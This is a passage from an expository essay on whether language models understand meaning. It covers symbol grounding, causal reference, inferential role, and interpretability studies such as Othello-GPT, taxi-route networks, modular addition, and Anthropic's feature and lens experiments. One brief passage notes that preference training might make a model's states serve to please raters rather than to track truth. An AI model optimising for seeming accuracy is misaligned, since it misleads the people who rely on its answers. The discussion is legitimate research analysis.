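The system lacks grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. Harnad thinks only some words need to be grounded through the senses. Suppose a system has learned to recognize horses and stripes by sight. If you tell it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognize a zebra the first time it sees one, because "zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes." So even on his view, text can teach a great deal of meaning to a system that already has a few grounded words.

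Harnad was writing about programs that follow explicit rules for combining symbols. He didn't count neural networks among them, and he proposed using networks to connect names with sights. But the dictionary is still a fair comparison for a model trained only on text, because the model receives nothing but tokens, and their code numbers are as arbitrary as Chinese characters were to Searle. Harnad also thought grounding was a problem only for people trying to model the mind. If a program only has to be useful, as an automated dictionary does, he saw no reason to demand that its symbols mean anything to it.

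The octopus comes from Bender and Koller's 2020 paper. Two people, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and begins to answer in place of one of them. As van Duijn and colleagues retell the story, the octopus manages small talk but fails when the other islander asks for help against a bear. The slides for a lecture, Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, contain a short version of the argument, which amounts to this:

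1. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings.
2. Training gives a language model only forms.
3. Even an intelligent learner that gets only forms can learn nothing but patterns in those forms.
4. So a language model doesn't learn meanings.

The argument depends on the claim that even an intelligent learner couldn't learn meaning from text alone, and the bear example is meant to make that claim convincing. But the octopus, which can't give useful advice about a bear attack, had only two people's messages to learn from. Chatbots can give sensible advice about bears because people have written so much about them. A critic who says this advice isn't evidence that chatbots understand can't then treat the octopus's failure as evidence that it doesn't.

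Bender also argues that the meaning of a text isn't in the text. She gives the example of someone who wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other person says yes. "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," says the first. "I didn't say that," the other replies. The conventional meanings of the words are only a starting point, and people work out the rest from common sense and what they take each other to intend. She also says that comparing language models to children is misleading, because children learn to talk by interacting with other people. She is right that conversation involves more than the meanings of words. But the octopus thought experiment was supposed to show something stronger, that a learner can't get even the conventional meanings from text.

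Searle's argument applies to any program, no matter what it is connected to. The objections from Harnad and from Bender and Koller depend on what the system has had contact with. All four would deny that a text-only model understands, but they can disagree about a robot. Harnad says a system would be grounded if it could recognize, sort and talk about things in the world as well as people can, but Searle wouldn't consider that enough for understanding.

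### Talking about things you have never met

People also use words for things they have never come across. Many people have heard only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he came up with the axioms of arithmetic. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that Richard Dedekind had them first. Yet when these people use Peano's name, they are still talking about Peano and are wrong about him, rather than talking about Dedekind. Kripke's explanation was that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of use. People who knew Peano used his name, and others picked it up from them and passed it on, eventually to us.

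According to Millière and Buckner, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words could refer to things as people's words do, through a chain of earlier speakers. The people who wrote the training text belonged to that chain, so the model could be its next link, provided that it counts as part of the language community. A model trained on biographies of Churchill has an indirect but real connection to him, unlike Putnam's ant, whose trail in the sand only happened to look like him. If they are right, a system's words can be about things in the world that it has never had contact with.

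The main objection is that the model may lack the necessary intention. Kripke said that when you pick up a name, you must intend to use it for the same thing as the person you got it from. If you like the sound of "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you aren't talking about the emperor. It is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Koch argues that the model's design can replace the intention, since developers build it to continue the patterns of use in its training text. Pepp would drop the requirement, because people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and mere repetition may be enough to pass a name on.

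There is some support for Koch's suggestion. If you tell a chatbot that your aardvark's name is Napoleon, it will normally use the name for the aardvark in that conversation and for the emperor in others. So it keeps track of the difference that Kripke's requirement was meant to capture. Pepp's view makes it very easy to refer to something. A real parrot that had learned to repeat "Napoleon" might then be referring to the emperor, though few people would say it understood anything about him.

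### Meaningful words without a speaker who understands them

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald accept this gap between meaning and understanding. As Millière and Buckner explain, Lederman and Mahowald treat language models as cultural technologies, whose output inherits its meaning from the text that people wrote. In the same way, a medical textbook in a library has meaning even though the library doesn't understand medicine. Borg similarly argues that a model's sentences can have ordinary content even though the model lacks the "original intentionality" that agency and conscious understanding require.

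This seems the most natural way to describe much of what a chatbot does. It explains how you can learn something true about Peano from one, which would be strange if its words meant nothing. But it gives little support to the view that models understand, because a critic could agree that every sentence a model writes has a meaning and still insist that nothing in the machine understands it.

Lederman and Mahowald raise a difficulty for their own theory. Language models can invent names for new things, including parts of pictures they draw with keyboard characters. Suppose a chatbot draws a harbour this way, labels one boat the *Marigold*, and then describes where it is heading. Nobody had used that name for that boat before, so there is no chain of use for the model to join. Introducing a new name seems to require an intention to name something.

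They propose crediting a model with beliefs and intentions if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but it gives up part of the theory's original appeal, which was to explain how a machine's words could have meaning with no mind behind them. Pepp suggests something more modest, a basic ability to have a particular object in mind, which needn't involve beliefs. That may be enough for the *Marigold*, since the model only has to keep track of which boat it named, but this falls far short of understanding what a boat is.

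### Relations between concepts

A different reply is that words don't always get their meaning from things. Nobody has ever seen a prime number, and perpetual motion machines don't exist, but both terms have meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. Someone who understands "prime number" knows that 7 is prime, that 9 isn't because it equals 3 × 3, and that there is always a larger prime. All of this is available in text, and text is good evidence of how concepts are related because people use those concepts when they write.

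This reply is strong for mathematics but much weaker for words like "left" and "right". You could learn from text that they are opposites, and that turning left four times brings you back to where you started. But the same is true of turning right, so you couldn't work out from these relations which is which.

A few examples might be enough to fix that. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples of a handful of direction words in a small grid world, described in text. The model could then use direction words that weren't in the examples. It could still do this when the experimenters rotated the whole world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. This suggests the model had already learned how the directions were related and needed the examples only to line them up with the grid. The grid was text, so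 the model still had no contact with real space, but the result fits Harnad's idea that a few grounded words can support many others.

Critics often object to this theory's holism. If a word's meaning depends on its whole network of relations, then changing one belief could change every meaning. Someone who learns that whales aren't fish would mean something new by "whale", "fish" and perhaps "sea", and two people with different beliefs about whales could never quite disagree about them. Defenders can reply that meanings only need to be similar, but it is hard to specify how similar. The problem is real, but it applies to people as much as to language models, so it doesn't show that models lack something people have.

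Millière and Buckner mention two objections that are specific to models. First, Ned Block's version of the theory, on which Piantadosi and Hill draw, included links from the senses and links to behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. Second, it is unclear whether the patterns that a model learns are inferences. A model might produce "7 is prime" because the phrase is common, or it might use the fact to work out that 7 sweets can't be divided equally among 3 children. The concept seems to play its proper role only in the second case, and we can't tell which case applies just from knowing that the model learned from text.

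### What training selects for

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière start from the fact that a representation must be able to be wrong. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a brain state in frogs that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state stood for whatever caused it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. On a common view, it stands for flies because natural selection favoured it for detecting them, so the frog makes an error when a bee triggers it.

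Training is also a kind of selection, and pretraining favours internal states that help predict text. Suppose many web pages repeat the myth that you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. A base model that completes a sentence with the myth has done what pretraining selected it to do. Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human preferences changes this. People prefer accurate answers, so this training favours internal states that help the model get facts right. Those states can then have the function of tracking the world, and when the model repeats the myth, it is making a mistake about the wall.

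Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, disagrees. He says that this later training controls the output without significantly altering the internal representations, and he points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. But Mollo and Millière's claim is about the function of internal states, and a state could change very little yet gain a new function if training now preserved it for a different reason. Developers have also relied much more on later training since 2024, so evidence from the early GPT models is less relevant to current ones.

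A more serious worry is that people reward answers that seem accurate to them. The states might then have the function of pleasing the raters, and often be accurate only as a side effect. Training on checked results avoids this problem, because the reward depends on whether the program runs or the sum is right. But those checks mostly concern mathematics and code, so they do more to connect a word like "divisor" to its meaning than a word like "wall". Even if a model does represent the wall, it may not understand it. The frog represents flies, but most of us would hesitate to say it understands what a fly is.

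### Do images, tools and actions help?

Many current models accept images and sound as well as text. A model trained on captioned photographs learns from more than linguistic forms, so the octopus argument as it stands doesn't apply to it. Harnad's premise that the system has only symbols to go on is also false for such a model. He proposed grounding symbols with a network that learns to match names with sensory images, and training on captioned photographs is a lot like that.

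But Harnad didn't think a camera was enough. An image doesn't mean anything by itself, and a system has to use its images to tell things apart and identify them. Models are uneven at this. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models that take images struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and a 2026 study that found many of the known problems remained. So a model might have good grounding for "horse" and poor grounding for "under".

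Searle's critics at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. His premises hold, but this answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because it infers what the robot lacks from what the man inside doesn't know. In the original room, the symbols for "hamburger" arrived whether or not there was a hamburger nearby. In the robot, they could arrive because there is one in front of the camera, even if the man doesn't know it.

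Tools let a model act and get feedback on the result. For example, an agent that deletes a file and then tries to open it will get an error message. van Duijn and colleagues say that this provides the kind of connection between perception and action that sceptics asked for. They add that the feedback reaches the model mostly as text, that it changes the weights only if developers use the records for further training, and that the agent can't get hurt. For words like "file" and "delete", it hardly seems to matter that the feedback is text, because files exist inside computers and people also learn that one is missing by reading an error message. It matters more for a word like "bear", because an agent can read about bears but never meets one.

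Van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment that tests whether acting in this way changes a model's internal representations. If Mollo and Millière are right, a model needs neither images nor a body to represent the world, and neither is sufficient. Whether it represents the world depends on whether training selected its internal states for getting the world right. A text-only model that developers rewarded for accuracy might therefore meet this condition even though a model trained only to predict the next frame of a video might not.

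Pavlick has argued that we should settle the question by studying models' representations to see whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. The findings could count for or against the claim that a learner given only text learns only patterns in the text. They would not persuade Searle, because he thinks a program could have any structure and still understand nothing.

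## Do models form internal representations of what a text is about?

There is a mathematical reason to expect that a network trained only on prediction will learn something about a text's subject: predicting a text well and compressing it into a small file are the same task. Suppose you and a friend have copies of the same language model, and you want to send her a text. Her copy computes the same probabilities as yours at every step, so you can agree on short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones, much as Morse code uses a single dot for "e". With the best possible code, a token of probability p costs:

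cost in bits = −log₂ p

A bit is a single 0 or 1. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The training loss measures the same quantity in different units, and dividing it by ln 2 (about 0.69) converts it to bits. So whenever training improves the model's predictions, it also makes the compressed file shorter.

The best way to shorten a file is often to find the rule that generates its contents. Addition modulo 113, for example, works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 is 126, which goes once round the clock and ends at 13. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, such sums. Without the rule, each answer could be any of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits to store, so the whole list takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. The rule "Add, and subtract 113 if the sum exceeds 112" takes less than 50 bytes and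 gives every answer, so the list doesn't need to be stored.

The training loss doesn't penalize a network for its size, so a big enough network could store this list and predict every sum in it perfectly. But people have written far too much text for any network to store all of it.

In 2018 the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed that understanding is a kind of compression. Roughly, you understand a subject better if you can store less about it and work out more useful information from what you stored. This fits the intuition that EQUATION understands falling objects better than LOOK-UP.

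Compression alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. A program that makes zip files shortens a text by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies. It works equally well on a love letter and a list of car parts, and nobody thinks it understands either. Wilkenfeld could reply that it compresses badly and that you can't get anything new out of the file. But even an excellent compressor might have found only a short rule for how the data look, not for what produced them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add that any efficient compressor will have internal states that correlate with whatever produced the data, and that a correlation isn't yet a representation.

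### Information and use

An internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. A tree's rings carry information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use that information. Researchers therefore need a test for each condition.

To test for information, they use a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a property from the network's internal activity. The simplest kind computes a score:

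score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of numbers describing the network's activity at one point, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. If the score is positive, the probe classifies the property as present. A more complicated probe can find more, but it might be computing the answer itself. To guard against this, researchers can run the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

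To test whether a network uses information found in its internal activity, researchers deliberately change that activity, which is called an intervention, and see whether the output changes as predicted. If the information is present but the network doesn't use it, changing it should not affect the output.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied both tests to a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning a direction in the network's activity that seems to represent something. This feature became active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned it, in many languages and under descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". It reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its own physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

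This meets both conditions and also shows that the feature can be wrong, since Claude isn't a bridge. But raising the feature to ten times its maximum is a crude intervention. It shows that the feature can affect the output, but is weaker evidence of what the feature does at normal levels.

Beckmann and Queloz count this as "conceptual understanding", the lowest of three tiers, in which a single internal state connects many descriptions of the same thing. In the middle tier, "state-of-the-world understanding", a model connects its concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and may also keep track of facts that change. The top tier is "principled understanding", in which a model has replaced many separate facts with a rule that generates them. The evidence for the upper tiers comes mostly from much smaller networks.

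### A network that plays Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board with 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour several times, a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as C4 or H6. The network was never given the board or the rules, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4. In new games, its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

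To check whether the model had memorized its training games, Li and colleagues retrained it without any Othello games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. It still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The simplest probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Slightly more flexible probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network, so their accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

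For the interventions, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They then compared the moves the network favoured with the legal moves on the altered board. On 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors. If the change had not affected its predictions, the average would have been 2.68. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the corresponding averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These impossible boards are the best evidence, because the network can't have learned the legal moves on them from any game in its training data.

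But the failure of the simple probes left room for doubt. Beckmann and Queloz compare the network to a climate model with no variable for jet streams. An expert can find jet streams in its results, but we wouldn't say the model understands them. If only a complicated probe can find the Othello board, perhaps the network doesn't really represent it either.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by training simple probes to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. The probes were almost perfectly accurate. The network recorded discs as "mine" or "yours", which makes sense because the same rule then works for both players. Nanda and colleagues could also control the network's moves by adding or subtracting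 the corresponding directions in its activations.

Beckmann and Queloz treat this as state-of-the-world understanding of a changing situation. It is a good example, but the network doesn't rely only on its representation of the board. It seems to use that representation less towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler methods work when few squares are left. Some of its units track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage.

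### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Some of the best evidence against such representations comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, written as a series of turns such as "East" and "North". The real map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street between them.

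The networks did extremely well by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their internal activity also seemed to carry information about where the taxi was. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that the networks' routes implied, it looked little like Manhattan. Some streets ran in physically impossible directions, and some passed over other streets. The networks' route planning also broke down when the experimenters added detours.

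Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to explain how a network with such a bad map can choose such good turns. Two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. They also prove that a network whose next-token predictions were always exactly right would have to be consistent with the whole map, but predictions that are right almost every time guarantee much less.

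They therefore designed tests that went beyond the next step. A network with a coherent map should allow the same set of onward journeys after two routes to the same corner, and a different set after routes to different corners. The taxi networks did badly on these tests, despite their good predictions. So did a network trained on championship games of Othello, although one trained on computer-generated games did well. Vafa and colleagues also gave logic puzzles to existing large language models and found that a model could do well on some tasks without a coherent picture of the puzzle.

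In terms of the three tiers, the taxi networks had only a patchy state-of-the-world understanding. They tracked something like the taxi's location, but had no consistent set of facts about how the locations connect. The detours are also one of Woodward's what-if questions. A driver who understands the city can tell you how to get home if the police close a road, but the networks often couldn't.

### Addition modulo 113

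The clock with 113 hours comes from a real experiment. Around the same time as his work on Othello, Nanda and other colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on examples of addition modulo 113, such as "55 + 71 = 13", without giving it the rule. As Beckmann and Queloz describe, it soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as we would expect if it had memorized the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

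They examined the network and found that it had learned to add by turning round a circle. Each number corresponds to an angle, with 113 steps in a full turn, so one step is about 3.19°. The number 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. Their sum is 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 13 steps (41.4°). Dropping the full turn is the same as subtracting 113, so the answer is 13.

The network represents an angle A by the position of a point on the circle, given by the two numbers cos A and sin A. To combine the angles A and B, it uses a standard identity from trigonometry:

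cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

This needs only multiplication, addition and subtraction, which a network can do. The network then gives each possible answer, with angle C, a score based on cos(A + B − C). The right answer's angle matches A + B, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible value, and it gets the highest score.

On a single circle, the right answer, 13, scores only slightly higher than its neighbors. The numbers 12 and 14 are one step of 3.19° away, so they score the cosine of 3.19°, which is 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles with larger steps. Doubling every angle lowers the scores of 12 and 14, but 69 and 70 now score 0.998 because they are about a full turn away from 13. On the original circle, 69 and 70 are on the opposite side from 13 and score almost −1. The network adds up the scores from five circles with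 different step sizes, which gives the right answer a clearly higher total than the other numbers.

The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different stages of training. They removed the circle method to measure how well the network did from memory, and removed everything else to measure how well the method worked alone. The method had formed gradually while the network was still relying on memorized answers. Accuracy on new sums then jumped as training removed those answers.

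This shows compression, but the researchers had encouraged it by adding a penalty for large weights, known as weight decay, which favors simpler solutions. The change happened consistently only with weight decay.

Beckmann and Queloz consider this principled understanding, because one method replaces thousands of separate facts and works on new cases. That seems right for this one operation, but the understanding is very narrow. The network couldn't work out the answer for a 100-hour clock, because it has no input for the number of hours. Beckmann and Queloz call this "crystallized" understanding. They distinguish it from "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle for a new kind of problem, which they say is usually harder for language models.

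### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a principle that a network had a good opportunity to learn and found that it hadn't. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which allowed very accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

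F is the force between a planet and the Sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, had also learned something like Newton's law.

Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the correct forces for our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining forces were poor, though this step should have been easy if it already had an internal version of Newton's laws.

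Next, Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's answers. On five samples, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

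In a similar experiment, researchers trained a network to predict Othello moves, then trained it further to report the whole board. The boards it reported often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on a mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. The network had recovered only enough of the board to choose a legal move.

This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' because the two experiments tested different things. Li and colleagues changed a trained network's internal representation of the board and found that its next moves changed too. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would rely on such a representation when it learned a new task. A network could use a representation for the task it was trained on without being able to apply it to anything else. Most of us would call that limited understanding, since a person who understood the board could also tell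 who had more discs.

A more recent study, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), complicates the result about orbits. It used a simplified version of the task and varied how many past positions the network was given. With many positions, the network fitted an ellipse to them, as Kepler would have done, but with only the last two it learned a Newtonian model. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is what you need to apply Newton's laws, but they aren't enough to draw an ellipse.

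A network that predicts forces badly isn't necessarily a collection of tricks, because it could be modeling orbits as ellipses, which are compact and accurate. This also illustrates the problem with defining understanding as compression. Kepler's ellipse summarizes a planet's path very well, but you can't use it to work out what would happen if the Sun lost half its mass, as you can with Newton's law.

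### Unspoken words inside Claude

Anthropic has since looked for representations inside full-sized chatbots. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) mostly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a new method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens identifies a direction in the model's activity that tends to make the model produce that token, either immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these directions by averaging over 1,000 texts. They can then read the model's activity at any point as a list of words it is disposed to produce, many of which never appear in its output.

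One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and in its middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else alone, the answer changed to "6".

They tried this on 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

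Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number of legs. If swapping the "spider" direction had changed the answer directly, because that direction contained some "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The same direction can also serve several purposes. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Swaps worked much less reliably in a wider set of tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, succeeding in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred when the original word had appeared only weakly in the lens, and swaps of numbers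 failed especially often. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may miss where it represents them.

A different experiment tested whether the model plans ahead. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) had already traced how an earlier Claude model plans a poem. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and asked it to complete the couplet. Before the model began writing the second line, the lens showed "fight". The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The planned rhyme therefore affected both the last word and the word leading up to it.

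This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's computation concerns only the next token. The model still outputs one token at a time, but an internal state about a later word helps determine the current one. The rhyme doesn't fit neatly into the three tiers, since it is a plan for the model's own text rather than a fact about soldiers. The spider example fits better because it involves an animal that the prompt described but didn't name, and a fact about how many legs that animal has.

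The most useful experiment for distinguishing the information a model represents from the information it uses involved passages in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or detect a switch between languages. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected inserted French sentences. The information was therefore present in every task, but the model used this representation of it only when it had to report the language or work something out from it, which a probe alone would not have shown.

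These directions account for at most 10% of the variation in the network's activity. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active ones, the model still wrote fluently and judged almost as well whether a review was positive or negative. It did much worse at writing sonnets and at answering questions with an unstated intermediate step. Its performance on maths problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

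Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between a thought you are aware of and the automatic adjustments that keep you upright. The comparison comes from a theory of how information becomes consciously accessible in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

These results call for some caution, partly because Anthropic was studying its own models. Researchers can also use the method on open models, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

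A critic such as Bender might also point out that the lens defines every direction by the word it makes the model produce, so the model may represent the word "spider" and not the animal. The experiments don't rule this out, because a model that learned about spiders mostly from text would connect the word to "web" and "eight legs" in either case. But they count against the claim that the model only joins words that often appear together. The model went from a description to an unstated concept and from there to an answer, and changing the concept usually changed the answer to match.

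### Do small networks tell us anything about large ones?

Beckmann and Queloz call the Othello network a "fruit fly" experiment. Othello has 64 squares, three possible states for each, and complete information about every move. A language model is trained on texts that leave things out and contradict each other, about a world with no fixed list of objects. A network that can track an Othello board may not be able to track the characters in a novel. The addition network is even further from ordinary language, since it was trained only on sums.

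The objection is good, but it applies equally to the evidence against understanding. The network that predicted orbits had 109 million weights, far fewer than a modern chatbot, and it learned only from coordinates. If we can't tell from Othello-GPT whether chatbots have coherent models of the world, we can't tell from the taxi networks either.

Small networks can show what is possible. Othello-GPT, though small, disproves the claim some people have made that a system trained on next-token prediction could never learn more than which tokens tend to follow which. The taxi networks show that good predictions don't guarantee a good internal model. Researchers have to examine a chatbot directly to find out whether it is more like Othello-GPT or the taxi networks.

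In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with accuracy of up to 99%. This makes it less likely that the original result was a peculiarity of one network. But these models had also learned from Othello games, so the study doesn't show what a model learns about a board game, or a city, from ordinary text.

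Researchers have also examined how chatbots add, which allows a more direct comparison. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses several methods at once. One part of the network estimates that the answer is near 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and another that its last digit is 5. Together they give 95. Some of these calculations work in cycles, like those in the small network, but the small network combined its calculations into a single elegant method. Beckmann and Queloz call the chatbot's mix of methods a "bag of tricks".

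They think this is typical, and that a large language model is a "motley mix" of memorized text, shallow shortcuts and general methods, which run in parallel and sometimes compete. One study they describe removed the parts of a model that mattered only in specific cases. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning was largely unaffected. This suggests that the general methods are real and partly separate from the memorized material.

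Researchers found a mechanism in language models that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, but shortcuts that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. As a result, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions. People make similar mistakes, though Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing and overriding them. So even if researchers find a good internal representation in a model, they still need to check whether it produced a particular answer.

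## What do successes and failures show about understanding?

Researchers can look inside only some models, so most claims about what a model understands rest on how well it does on tests. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance (how well someone does on a particular task) from competence (the underlying ability). Millière and Buckner warn that researchers can overestimate or underestimate competence when they judge it by performance. A student who has seen the exam paper in advance can get full marks without knowing the subject, and someone who knows how to multiply will still make mistakes multiplying two nine-digit numbers in her head.

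### Right for the wrong reason

A model may do well on a test because its training text contained the questions or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found a possible sign of it in scores on problems from an American school maths competition. People scored higher on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, so the 2025 problems were probably easier, but language models scored lower on them. The 2024 problems may have been in the models' training text.

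A problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the problems came from a website run by Thomas Bloom, who calls a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, which is useful but isn't the same as solving the problems.

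Shallow cues can also produce right answers. Linguists test for one such cue with phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are" rather than "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would choose "is". Millière and Buckner describe a stricter check, in which researchers trained models only on text where the subject came right next to the verb. A rule about neighbouring words would have worked perfectly in training, yet the models also got the verb right when many words separated it from its subject.

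Models have done badly on other checks. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) compared models' answers about physical scenes with their answers to smaller questions about what was in the scene and how it would behave. Models that got all the smaller questions right were hardly more likely to get the main question right, and sometimes less likely. The paper attributes this to models taking shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the smaller questions tested things the main question didn't require, but that seems unlikely to be true of all of them.

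### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams designed for people may not work for language models. An exam can test a person's understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake quickly.

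They call a set of questions a keystone if a person could answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. In notation, let f\*(x) be 1 if x is a correct use of the concept and 0 if it isn't, and let f(x) be somebody's own judgement. S is a keystone if, for every f that a human might have:

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but disagrees with it somewhere else. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

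In their main experiment, the keystone was a definition. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

- **Classifying examples:** the models got about 28% wrong, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper doubles this figure, to 55%, so that guessing scores 100%.)
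- **Producing examples:** they failed 40% of the time.
- **Editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept:** they failed 40% of the time.

In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme.

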